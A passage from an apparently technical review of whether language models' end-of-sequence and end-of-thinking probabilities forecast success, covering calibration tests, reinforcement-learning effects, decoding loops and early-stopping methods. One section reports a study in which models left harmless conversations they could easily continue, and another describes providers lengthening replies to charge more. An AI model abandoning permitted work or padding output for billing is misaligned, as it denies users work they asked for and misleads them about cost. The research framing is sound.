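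*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, interprets such a filter more generously. It compares how often cut-off outputs repeat themselves with and without the filter, and concludes that the filter helps a model distinguish completed from truncated output. But repetition is evidence about what a model writes when it fails to stop, and a model can write less repetitively without assigning any probability to a cut-off. A direct forecast would need examples in which cut-offs are marked, such as by a special token wherever a limit ended a run. The probability of that token would then forecast cut-offs, for the same reason that the stop token's probability can forecast natural ends.

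### Contexts unlike the training data

A model can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for each type of text. Suppose it gives stopping a 10% probability at certain points in both recipes and contracts, but 5% of the recipes and 15% of the contracts end there. Its probability is calibrated over an equal mixture of the two, but too high for recipes and too low for contracts. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their theory, which requires the loss to be hard to improve on each test set separately, not only on the pretraining data as a whole.

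A base model has had only pretraining, and chat conversations can be very unlike the text it was trained on. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured stopping probabilities at the ends of replies from a Qwen3 base model. The model put most of its stopping probability on the end-of-text token and only about 10⁻¹¹ on the end-of-turn token, which the chat version of Qwen3 favors. A researcher who measured only the end-of-turn token would conclude that the reply had almost no chance of ending. The base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 also favor different tokens, even though their configuration files list the same two stopping tokens.

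A model's own output is another unfamiliar context. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines how models become miscalibrated as they generate longer texts. The known remedies all increase log loss. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a procedure could fix the miscalibration without increasing log loss, but the procedure is impractical. An agent that has worked for hours is reading mostly its own text, so the third premise is weakest in the long runs where an overseer would most want a forecast.

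### How later training turns stopping into an action

Supervised fine-tuning normally keeps log loss, so the stopping probability can remain a forecast, but of where the example replies end instead of where web documents do. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were both better calibrated than the third, which had also been through direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They tested answers, not stop tokens, but according to the theory, the difference comes from the loss function, which applies to both.

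Reinforcement learning has no built-in preference for true frequencies. Suppose that stopping now earns an average reward of R₁ and continuing earns R₂. A model that stops with probability *p* earns

*p* × R₁ + (1 − *p*) × R₂.

This formula is linear in *p*, so the best stopping probability is one if stopping earns even slightly more than continuing, and zero if it earns slightly less. Under log loss, the best probability would be 5% if 5% of texts ended there, but that frequency does not appear here.

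Many developers also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which keeps the stopping probability from reaching 0 or 1. With the standard penalty, the best odds of stopping are the original odds multiplied by exp[(R₁ − R₂) ÷ β], where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original stopping probability is 5%, the difference in reward is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the new stopping probability is 28%. That figure depends on both how often the original model stopped and the difference in reward, and nobody can separate the two from the figure alone.

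A length penalty can change whether a model should stop, even if the chances of a correct answer with and without further work stay the same. Suppose 100 more tokens of checking would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 65%, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The checking would then add 0.05 to the expected reward before the penalty. At 0.0004 per token, the penalty is 0.04, so the model should continue. At 0.0006 per token, the penalty is 0.06, so it should stop.

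Several training reports show that such choices strongly affect length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a standard method without a length penalty drove response length toward zero, because short answers with no reasoning earned the reward. When the length penalty was removed from the paper's own method, responses grew without limit. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes responses that grew uncontrollably when almost every token earned a non-negative reward and the stop token earned no distinctive reward. Giving the whole reward at the stop token fixed the problem. *The Devil is in the EOS* trains image-captioning models directly to lower the stop token's probability, with the aim of producing more detailed captions.

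*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that PPO, a common training algorithm, averages its loss over the length of a response. Depending on the settings and the reward, this can favor longer or shorter responses, and one setting may favor shorter ones whether or not they are correct.

Length limits also push a model toward shorter responses unless developers mask the responses that get cut off. A response cut off before its final answer cannot reliably earn a reward, so training makes long responses rarer. *PAEC* (2026) reports that early in training about a tenth of responses hit the limit, and that the share then fell. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares masking cut-off responses with penalizing them, and the model trained with the penalty wrote more concisely. A model trained this way may stop before the limit without representing the limit, because the habits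 that led to long responses earned less reward.

The clearest case comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied on-policy distillation, in which a smaller student model writes responses and a larger teacher model scores each token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. The Qwen3 student ended its responses with the end-of-text token, while the teacher gave more probability to the end-of-turn token. If the student gives its token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives the same token 0.001, the score is about −6.7, a strong signal against stopping, even if the teacher would probably also end the response there.

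During training, the student's probability for its usual stop token fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero. The student often reached the correct answer early and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. The probability fell because of a mismatch between two stop tokens, and treating them as a single stopping action largely fixed the problem. A reader who took the falling probability as a forecast would have wrongly inferred that the answers were becoming less complete.

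More general evidence points the same way. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that such training often harms calibration even when accuracy improves. In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Li, Shi and colleagues found that chat models tuned on human feedback had become worse at predicting the next token of ordinary documents. None of this work measured stop tokens directly, but it gives reason to test the fourth premise rather than assume it.

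### One decision, many beliefs

Even when stopping is an action, it can depend on the model's estimate of its probability of success. For example, an agent might stop when that probability times the value of success is less than the penalty for continuing. The table shows this agent's choices when the penalty is 1.

| Probability of success | Value of success | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
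| 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | Stop |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.8 | Stop |
| 0.40 | 10 | 4.0 | Continue |
| 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 | Continue |

The agent stops when its probability of success is 0.05 and also when it is 0.40, but it continues at 0.05 if the prize is large enough. When it stops, an observer can infer only that the probability is below the cost divided by the value of the prize. An observer who knows neither the cost nor the value can't infer anything definite about the probability.

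The rule also assumes that stopping earns nothing. When an agent can stop and submit what it has, the decision depends on how much another step would improve the result. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) derives a rule for agents that choose how many tools to acquire: another step before stopping is worthwhile only if its expected gain in value, divided by its cost, is at least a fixed threshold. Costs already incurred do not affect this comparison. An agent may therefore stop because it already has a 95% chance of being right and little left to gain, or because it has a 2% chance and nothing is likely to help.

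### Models that leave conversations

Stopping may also express a preference that has little to do with success. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) compares three ways of letting language models leave conversations, or "bail". Depending on the method, the model could call a tool, write a set phrase, or answer a question, inserted after each of its replies, about whether it would prefer to continue or switch to a new conversation.

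Ensign and colleagues ran three openly available models on real conversations between people and other chatbots. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. Two problems inflate these figures. In a separate test, models left up to four times as often when a different model had written the replies in the conversation. And one Qwen model left 8,319 conversations when asked directly about leaving, but 1,852 of those exits (22%) were mistakes. For example, a model that had been translating messages might treat the question as another text to translate. After adjusting for both problems, the researchers estimate true rates of 0.06% to 7%.

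The order of the options also affected the models' choices. On 59 neutral prompts, one small model from the Hermes 3 family chose to leave 59% of the time when that option came first and 11% when the option to continue came first. This model was an outlier that left almost every kind of conversation, but order also affected other models, sometimes in opposite directions on different prompts.

Models left many conversations that would not have been hard to continue, including ones with insults, disgusting subjects and users who insisted on playing the assistant. One test prompt asks for a scene in which someone discovers a six-month-old tuna sandwich, which any of these models could write. An aversion to the subject, or learned associations with it, explains leaving there better than an expectation of failure does. Harmful requests also commonly led models to leave, but leaving was not just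 another form of refusal, since some attempts to talk models out of their safety training reduced refusals and increased leaving.

One category of leaving resembles a forecast of failure. A Qwen model sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, with the written explanation that it might give more inaccurate information. Ensign and colleagues caution that such explanations can be unreliable. A single leaving rate therefore mixes cases that may reflect expected errors with cases that almost certainly do not.

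It is less clear whether the rest counts as a preference. Changing the wording mostly changed how often models left, but changing the exit method also changed which prompts they left. A stable preference should not depend so much on the type of exit. Ensign and colleagues reply that human preferences also shift with the wording of a question. Either way, we cannot infer a probability of success from these choices, because the models were told that leaving would not affect the conversation, and nothing fixed the benefits or drawbacks of staying.

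### Holding value and cost fixed

A decision can still carry information about a belief if the experimenter controls the other quantities that affect it. In *Distinct value computations support rapid sequential decisions*, rats waited for water and could give up at any time. How long they waited depended on the size of the reward and on how rich recent rewards had been, so waiting time measured value. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, monkeys made a choice and then waited for a reward. The reward was always 2 ml of water, so the researchers could use waiting time to measure the monkeys' confidence that they had chosen correctly.

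Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence for language models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions without letting them abstain. When they then allowed abstention, low confidence in the first round predicted it far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. They also altered the hidden states of one model directly. Pushing them toward high confidence reduced abstention, and pushing them the other way increased it.

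The intervention is an imperfect test of belief. The researchers found the direction to push by comparing cases where the model's best answer was much more probable than abstaining with cases where the two were close, so the direction may encode some inclination to abstain as well as confidence. The earlier result does not have this weakness, because confidence was measured before abstaining was an option.

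*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that models' decisions about whether to attempt costly tasks were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but that those estimates were too optimistic. Decisions like these could accurately reflect what a model believes and still be a poor guide to what will happen.

An experiment on stopping could combine these methods. Researchers would save an agent's run at a chosen step and make many copies. They would let some copies continue without an exit, to measure how often the task succeeds from there. They would give other copies an exit worth zero, a stated penalty for continuing and a stated reward for success. If the penalty is 1 and an agent stops when success is worth 4 but continues when it is worth 10, its choices imply a probability of success between 0.1 and 0.25. Kalai and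 colleagues propose similar scoring for questions: a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds *t*, so a penalty of 9 sets the threshold at 90%.

The experiment would also need to rule out other reasons for stopping. Randomizing the order of the options would deal with the bias that Ensign and colleagues found. Giving some copies a rude user and others a polite one, with the same task and payoffs, would reveal any preference about the conversation. To separate the effect of evidence from that of elapsed time, researchers could borrow a method from *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents that have seen only useless search results with agents at the same step that saw a useful one earlier. An agent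 that stops only because of elapsed time would behave the same way in both groups.

Researchers can use stated payoffs to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices only if the payoffs influence those choices. When Zhang and colleagues set a penalty of 0.05 per search and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, their smaller models still waited until the deadline to answer. Researchers could check whether payoffs influence an agent by first offering it gambles with known odds. If it ignores the payoffs even when the prompt states the probability of winning, they can't infer its beliefs from its choices on real tasks.

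Even a successful version would measure only the overall probability of success, which combines the risk of shutdown with the risk of failure. An agent with an 80% chance of being allowed to finish and a 50% chance of succeeding if it does has a 40% chance overall, as does an agent with those two probabilities reversed. Both would make the same choices at every price. To separate the two risks, the researchers would have to vary the announced risk of shutdown while leaving the task unchanged.

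## How accurate end-of-sequence probabilities are

The case for reading a stopping probability as a forecast of a natural end rests on log loss, which rewards a model for assigning probabilities that match true frequencies. Researchers can test whether trained models do this. The most direct tests, done on translation systems in 2019, showed large errors.

### How to test a stop token

Researchers test a stop token's calibration by feeding a model texts it did not train on, one token at a time. At each position, they record the stopping probability and whether the text ended there. They then group the positions by probability, such as 0–5% and 5–10%, and compare each group's average probability with the share of its positions where the text ended.

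End-of-sequence probabilities have to be tested on texts the model didn't write. If software generates text by sampling from the model's full probabilities, that text ends at 30% of the positions where the model gives stopping a 30% probability, however wrong that figure would be for human writing.

A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between stated probability and actual frequency across groups, giving larger groups more weight. The standard version considers only the most probable token at each position, so it misses most stopping probabilities, because the stop token is rarely the most probable one. Small errors in these low probabilities can add up. If the true chance of ending is 0.1% at each of 500 steps, about 61% of texts continue past the last step. If the model's stopping probability is 1% at each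 step, fewer than 1% of its texts get that far, although the error at each step is only 0.9 percentage points.

### Translation models in 2019

In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) tested six publicly available translation models. At each position, the model had the source sentence and the correct translation up to that point, so its earlier mistakes could not affect its predictions. They used a version of calibration error that covers every token, not only the most probable one. All six models were miscalibrated. The worst, which translated English into Vietnamese, was right 82% of the time when its average confidence was 98%.

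The stop token was much worse calibrated than other common tokens. In one English–German model, only 60% of the stop predictions made with 90–95% confidence were correct. The older recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, overestimated the probability of stopping, whereas the one transformer underestimated it. That transformer was trained with label smoothing, which sets a target of 0.9 instead of 1 for the correct token and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. This trains a model to assign a probability below 1 even when the ending is certain, which may explain the transformer's error.

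Kumar and Sarawagi suggest, with a "perhaps", that the models make too little use of coverage, meaning how much of the source sentence the translation has dealt with so far. Their remedy adjusts the probabilities of a finished model. It estimates coverage from attention, the weights that determine how much each source token contributes to the next output token. A source token counts as covered once its accumulated weight exceeds 0.35. If *c* is the covered share, the method multiplies the stop token's probability by

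σ(*w*₁(*c* − *w*₂)),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are constants fitted on separate examples. With *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.5, for instance, a translation that has covered 30% of its source keeps about 12% of its stopping probability, and one that has covered 90% keeps about 98%. A second step then rescales the probabilities of all tokens.

The remedy reduced calibration error in all six models, from 9.8% to 3.5% in the English–Vietnamese one, and slightly improved most of the translations. But these figures combine both steps and all tokens, so they do not show how much of the problem was due to coverage. The coverage factor also cannot exceed one, so it cannot correct a model that gives stopping too little probability.

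Later evidence supports a weaker form of the coverage explanation. *Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective* (2024) found that stopping probabilities were significantly lower after translations that had left out part of the source, so the model did respond to missing content. However, leaving out more words also removes more low-probability choices, which raises the translation's overall probability, and the stopping probability did not fall fast enough to cancel that advantage.

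### Why the most probable translation can be empty

Translation systems usually look for the most probable output with beam search, which keeps only a few of the best partial translations at each step and can miss it. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a token cannot raise a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

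In a test of an English–German transformer on 2,169 English sentences, the most probable output for 51.8% of them was empty, meaning a stop token with nothing before it. The same was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search never returned an empty translation, but only because it failed to find the most probable output for more than half of the sentences.

A model can rank an empty translation above full ones while giving a low probability to stopping at once. The empty translation's probability is just the probability of stopping at the first step, whereas a full translation's is the product of one probability per token. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) gives an example from a German–English model. Its average log-probability per token is −0.51, so a typical 20-word translation has a log-probability of about −10.2,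 or roughly 1 in 27,000. The empty translation's is −9.41, which makes it more probable than the 20-word translation, but the model would still produce it only about once in 12,000 samples. Nearly all the remaining probability is spread over very many longer translations.

Sampling confirms that empty outputs are rare. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from models for six language directions. Among held-out sentences from the training data, 7.2% to 29.1% had at least one empty translation, depending on the direction. Those sentences had an average of 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples. The samples were also about as long as human translations, while beam search usually produced shorter ones. Much of the bias towards short output therefore comes from searching for the most probable text.

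The stopping probability at the first position was still too high. Shi and colleagues had removed all empty translations from the training data, so the stop token should have been among the least probable first tokens. In the German–English model, it was thousands of times more probable than the least probable token, which had a probability of about 1 in 47 million. Shi and colleagues attribute this to using the same stop token for texts of every length. Its vector has to match the hidden states at the ends of both short and long sentences, so the token also gets some probability at positions where no sentence ends.

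They tested this by giving each length its own stop token. The probability of stopping at the first position fell to about 1 in 20 trillion, and the share of empty outputs from a very wide beam search fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The new tokens were also exempt from label smoothing, which may have contributed to the drop. But a model with a single stop token, trained without any label smoothing, still gave stopping immediately a probability of about 1 in 7,600, so the separate tokens probably account for most of the change.

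*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) argues that it is reasonable to assign some probability to an empty output even when the training data contain none. Developers filter out empty translations because they occur, and few people would risk $1,000 to win $1 by betting that a test set has none. This argument supports a small probability as a belief about unfiltered translations, but log loss on the filtered data is still lowest when that probability is zero.

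The standard calibration test can also miss these errors because it considers only the most probable token. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) found that label smoothing usually increased how often the empty output outranked the beam search result, even though it improves calibration on that test.

### Models trained without a stop token

A shared stop token may also affect how a model handles length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) includes three experiments, one of which is the bracket experiment mentioned earlier. Each compares how models trained with and without a stop token handle sequences longer than those in training.

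In the bracket task, a model has to close two types of nested bracket in the right order. In the second task, it converts commands such as "walk left twice" into a list of robot actions. In the third, it translates German into English. For the robot and translation tasks, the researchers barred the models from emitting the stop token and ended each output at the best place themselves. Those scores therefore measure what the models wrote without testing whether they could stop at the right place.

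The table gives results for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The bracket scores measure how reliably a model put most of its closing-bracket probability on the correct type of bracket, and the robot scores are the share of action lists that were entirely correct.

| Task | Training length | Test length | With stop token | Without stop token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, up to 4 deep | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 60% | 86% |
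| Brackets, up to 6 deep | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 68% | 98% |
| Brackets, up to 8 deep | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 68% | 96% |
| Robot actions | up to 22 | up to 48 | 18% | 61% |

The gap was smaller for transformers on the same robot task, at 53% against 58%. In translation, removing the stop token made little difference and sometimes worsened the results. Newman and colleagues speculate that human language contains other cues to length, which both kinds of model can learn.

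The hidden states may explain why the stop token did harm. In the bracket models, they formed clusters according to which brackets were still open. Training with a stop token stretched these clusters by position in the text, so each state also encoded how many tokens had gone by. In sequences longer than any in training, the states bunched up at the ends of the clusters or left them, and the model made bracket errors. In the robot task, the states stopped moving between clusters once the stop token became the most probable token. If the researchers forced such a model to continue, it tended to repeat its last action or add irrelevant ones.

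In the robot task, these models stopped too early when they could end their own outputs. Their stopping probabilities on long sequences therefore reflected the lengths in the training data more than what the task required. Models could learn where a sequence could end without a stop token. A simple probe on the hidden states of bracket models trained without a stop token was 92% to 100% accurate at identifying where the longer strings could end, slightly more accurate than for models trained with one.

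### Text that never ends

A transformer that samples from its full set of probabilities will eventually stop, but most systems use decoding rules that exclude some tokens. Suppose a model gives one word 60%, another 30% and the stop token 10% at every step. Even if the 10% is perfectly calibrated, whether the text ends depends on the decoding rule. Full sampling ends it after about ten steps on average. Greedy decoding, which always picks the 60% word, never ends it, and neither does sampling from only the two most probable tokens.

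Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, prove that all the common decoding rules that exclude tokens can produce endless text in this way. In their tests, a simple recurrent network using greedy decoding ran past 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of its longest training example, on about 12% of prompts, but it never did so with full sampling. A small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, ran past 500 tokens on 38% of prompts with greedy decoding.

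One remedy is to keep the stop token among the options at every step. Another is to build a model whose stopping probability has to rise. In the self-terminating model that Welleck and colleagues propose, the stopping probability at step *t* is

1 − *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₜ,

where the network computes each factor *a* and none can exceed 1 − ε, for a small number ε that the designer picks. Every new factor shrinks the product, so the stopping probability can only increase, and it is always at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Once it passes 50%, even greedy decoding must stop.

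In the GPT-2 version, ε was 0.0025, which forces the stopping probability above 50% by token 277 regardless of the text. No output ran past 500 tokens, but the model became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average uncertainty) rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

A stopping probability that can only rise does not suit ordinary language, because a sentence can often continue past a point where it could have ended. In *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) give the example of a dataset containing both "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." The stopping probability should be high after "boy" and drop sharply if a comma follows. Their model keeps a rising minimum for the stopping probability but lets it move freely above that minimum. In their plots, the probability peaks where a text could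 end, such as after a full stop, and then falls again, as it does in an ordinary GPT-2.

With ε at 0.00001, this model predicted text as well as ordinary GPT-2, but its minimum end-of-sequence probability is only about 1% after 1,000 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 23% of its outputs ran past that length, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Raising ε to 0.0005 cut that share to 7% but made predictions slightly worse. It also raises the minimum to 39% by token 1,000, so the model cannot be calibrated on any kind of text that ends at that point less than 39% of the time. The minimum guarantees that outputs eventually end, but the designer sets it by choosing ε, regardless of the text.

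Formatting can also greatly change the stopping probability. Bai, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Semantics of the Unwritten*, tuned GPT-2 on stories and measured the probability it gave the stop token at each story's true end. When every paragraph, including the last, ended with a line break, the measured perplexity corresponded to a stopping probability of about 0.005%. When a new end-of-paragraph token replaced the line break, it corresponded to about 44%. They conclude that GPT-2 tends not to stop after a line break, even after tuning. In a related test on Chinese school essays, adding the paragraph token raised the share of outputs that ended with a stop token from 76% to 93%.

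### Measurements on current models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to group a current language model's stopping probabilities and compare them with where texts end. The 2019 figures don't show how accurate today's models are, because these models differ in design, size and training. Nakkiran and colleagues found calibration in pretrained models, but they measured it for the content of answers, on four datasets.

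*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* gives some reason not to assume that larger models have solved the problem. It compares the uncertainty in a model's own output with its log loss on human text, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. On two text datasets, the mismatch scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have a mismatch only about 11% smaller. This measure covers all tokens together, so the stop token's probabilities could be more or less accurate than the overall result suggests.

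Other recent studies measure the stopping probability at a known ending. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) did this for models that write radiology reports. Models gave the stop token little probability near the point where the reference report ended unless they had been trained on that token, in which case its probability peaked clearly there. Giving the stop token extra weight raised the peak but could also make reports too short.

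Preference tuning can lower the probability that a model assigns to stopping after a complete reply. *TD-DPO* (2026) gave models a complete reference reply from a dialogue about autism care, then let them continue for 16 more tokens and recorded the stopping probability at each step. This probability was consistently lower after direct preference optimization than after supervised fine-tuning alone, and a modified version of the preference method largely restored it. A lower probability is not necessarily less accurate, since a good reply could reasonably continue past the reference, but the result shows that tuning changed the probability while the text stayed the same.

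A company that sells access to a model can also change its stopping probabilities. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines ways a provider could lengthen replies to charge for more tokens. These methods sharply reduced the average stopping probability, and combining two of them generally did not reduce it much further. A user who saw the probability fall could not tell whether the task needed more work or the provider wanted a longer reply.

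Endless repetition persists in newer models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that openly available reasoning models often repeated the same text under greedy decoding or at low temperature, settings that favor the most probable tokens. Larger models looped less, but smaller models trained on a larger model's output looped significantly even when the larger one rarely did. One mechanism they identify is that the step that would make progress is hard to learn, so the model gives relatively more probability to an easy step that leads back to where it was. A loop can therefore start from errors in the probabilities of ordinary tokens, without any error in the stop token's probability.

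Some diffusion language models, which write in several passes, end their outputs too early. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) reports that 20% of one such model's outputs had a stop token before position 128 when stop tokens competed freely with other tokens. Forbidding the model to predict a stop token until the final pass nearly eliminated early endings, but left 22.9% of outputs with no ending. Accuracy was highest when the model could predict the stop token in every pass but the token was accepted only in the last.

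## What the end-of-thinking token says about the answer

The end-of-thinking token is a useful test case because the model's answer comes after it. Researchers can insert the token at any point in the reasoning, let the model answer, and compare that answer with the one it gives after reasoning longer.

A model may keep reasoning long after it has reached an answer, which researchers call overthinking. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, asked an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the first seven digits of pi. It wrote the right digits in its first paragraph, then spent more than ten further paragraphs rechecking them and considering whether the 3 before the decimal point counts.

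A stop signal could support three different claims: that the model is about to stop thinking, that its answer will no longer change, or that its answer is correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 4, and a model reaches 4 after 500 tokens, switches to 14 after 900, and checks 14 until it ends its reasoning at 2,000.

| Tokens so far | Current answer | About to stop? | Answer final? | Answer correct? |
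|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 14 | No | Yes | No |
| 1,990 | 14 | Yes | Yes | No |

Stopping this model at 600 tokens would rescue the answer. Stopping it at 1,000 would save tokens but still give the wrong one.

### A near tie between stopping and continuing

The most direct signal is the end-of-thinking token's own probability. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, compare it, at the end of each sentence, with the probability of the likeliest other token. Their rule ends the reasoning when

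log[P(likeliest other token) ÷ P(end-of-thinking token)] ≤ τ.

For most models τ is 0.1, so the reasoning ends once the rival token is at most about 10.5% more probable than the end-of-thinking token. If the rival has a probability of 40%, the reasoning ends when the end-of-thinking token has 37%, because the logarithm of their ratio is 0.08, but continues when it has 30%, because the logarithm is 0.29.

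The rule uses a ratio because a small gap between two probabilities can be misleading. When a model is very uncertain, the most likely token might have a probability of 2% and the end-of-thinking token 0.1%. The gap is only 1.9 percentage points, but the first token is 20 times as probable. With one model on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the rule scored 67.2% using the ratio and 35.0% using the gap.

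Song and colleagues tested six models on four mathematics benchmarks and two science benchmarks. The table shows averages over all six benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy without ThinkBrake | Accuracy with ThinkBrake | Change in thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | −26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | −18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | −15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | −8.2% |
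| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | −30.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | −13.5% |

The averages hide large losses on hard problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 76.2% to 62.8% on the 2025 one. Song and colleagues blame flawed reasoning that came after the right answer but before ThinkBrake ended the run, rather than ThinkBrake stopping too soon. Of 16 AIME problems that ThinkBrake got wrong but the model could have got right by stopping at the best point, ThinkBrake had stopped before that point on only two.

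This explanation is incomplete, because the same model scored higher when it was allowed to finish reasoning. The reasoning that ThinkBrake cut must have corrected more answers than it made wrong. A geometry problem in the paper is consistent with this. The model had the right interpretation after about 2,700 tokens, then began to doubt it. ThinkBrake stopped it at about 12,800 tokens, when it was confident in a wrong answer. When it was allowed to continue, it corrected itself.

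ThinkBrake's signal concerns the first claim, that the model is about to stop, but the experiment tests whether answers are correct after the stop. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used an average of 19,294 thinking tokens on its own and 12,830 with ThinkBrake, which suggests that the model was often not about to stop when ThinkBrake stopped it. A stopping probability near one half still leaves a roughly even chance of continuing, and if the next word is "Wait", the probability can drop sharply, as in the earlier "because" example. Song and colleagues did not check the end-of-thinking token's calibration the way the 2019 translation tests did for stop tokens.

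The paper also proves that its rule is equivalent to adding a fixed bonus, τ, to the end-of-thinking token's score at each sentence end and then picking the highest-scoring token. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the best τ was 2.5, which ends the reasoning even when another token is 12 times as probable. The best τ depends on the model, so the same probability ratio does not mean the same thing in every model.

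Training can build in such a preference. Song and colleagues tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on about 1,300 pairs of runs, with the ThinkBrake version marked as preferred. The tuned model used 9% to 28% fewer thinking tokens with no intervention, while its accuracy changed much less, by between −2.6 and +3.6 percentage points.

### Whether the answer has settled

Wang and colleagues ignore the end-of-thinking token's probability and measure what would follow the token. After each paragraph of reasoning, their method:

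1. inserts the end-of-thinking token, usually followed by the words "Final answer:";
2. computes the probabilities for the next token, without generating a full answer;
3. calculates the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability;
4. removes the insertion and lets the reasoning continue, unless the recent entropy values have stopped varying.

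Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. The rule triggers a stop when the entropy stays stable for long enough, even if it is high.

To check the signal, the researchers sampled 128 answers after each paragraph and measured the share that were correct. On many questions this share leveled off early, sometimes within the first 10% to 20% of the token budget, and the entropy leveled off at about the same time. They tested DeepSeek models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2025 AIME, the method used 12% to 22% fewer tokens than setting a fixed limit for every question, with no loss of accuracy.

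The signal tests the second claim, that the answer will no longer change. Its link to correctness depends on the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the researchers reported savings only after limiting the set to questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time by the end. A settled answer to one of these questions is usually correct because of how they were selected. On the full set, the method saved nothing compared with a fixed limit. When a model could not solve a question, the entropy often kept fluctuating until the tokens ran out. When more reasoning made the answers worse, the entropy settled too late or not at all.

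The signal also works when a different model computes it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model could determine when to stop the 70-billion-parameter one, and a local Qwen model did the same for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a handful of AIME problems. Much of the information must therefore be in the written reasoning, available to any capable reader, and need not come from an expectation internal to the reasoning model.

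*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe to recognize when a model has reached its final answer. After the model finishes, a second model extracts the final answer, finds the first place in the reasoning where the steps lead to it, and checks that passage. Tokens before that place get the label 0, and tokens from there on get the label 1. The probe learns to predict these labels from the model's hidden states. In use, it ends the reasoning when most of its last ten predictions are 1.

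The labels don't depend on whether the answer is right. In the earlier example, they would be 0 while the model favored the correct 4 and would change to 1 when it reached the incorrect 14. The probe therefore has to predict which answer the model will end with, which is close to the second claim. The model may still abandon that answer for a while and then return to it.

Nagle and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, on MATH-500, the 2025 AIME, GPQA and the programming benchmark HumanEval. The probe shortened the reasoning by an average of 14% to 55%, depending on the benchmark. For 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, no rival method they tested offered both higher accuracy and shorter reasoning. When they cut the reasoning at many different points, accuracy stopped rising once the final answer first appeared,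 and the probe's results came close to that point.

The training data favor easier cases. The second model could not find a first appearance in about a quarter of the Qwen3-8B runs, and these discarded runs were longer, with a median of 5,691 tokens against 3,037 for the rest. The probe also depends on having been trained on similar subjects. A probe trained only on programming problems barely shortened the reasoning on GPQA.

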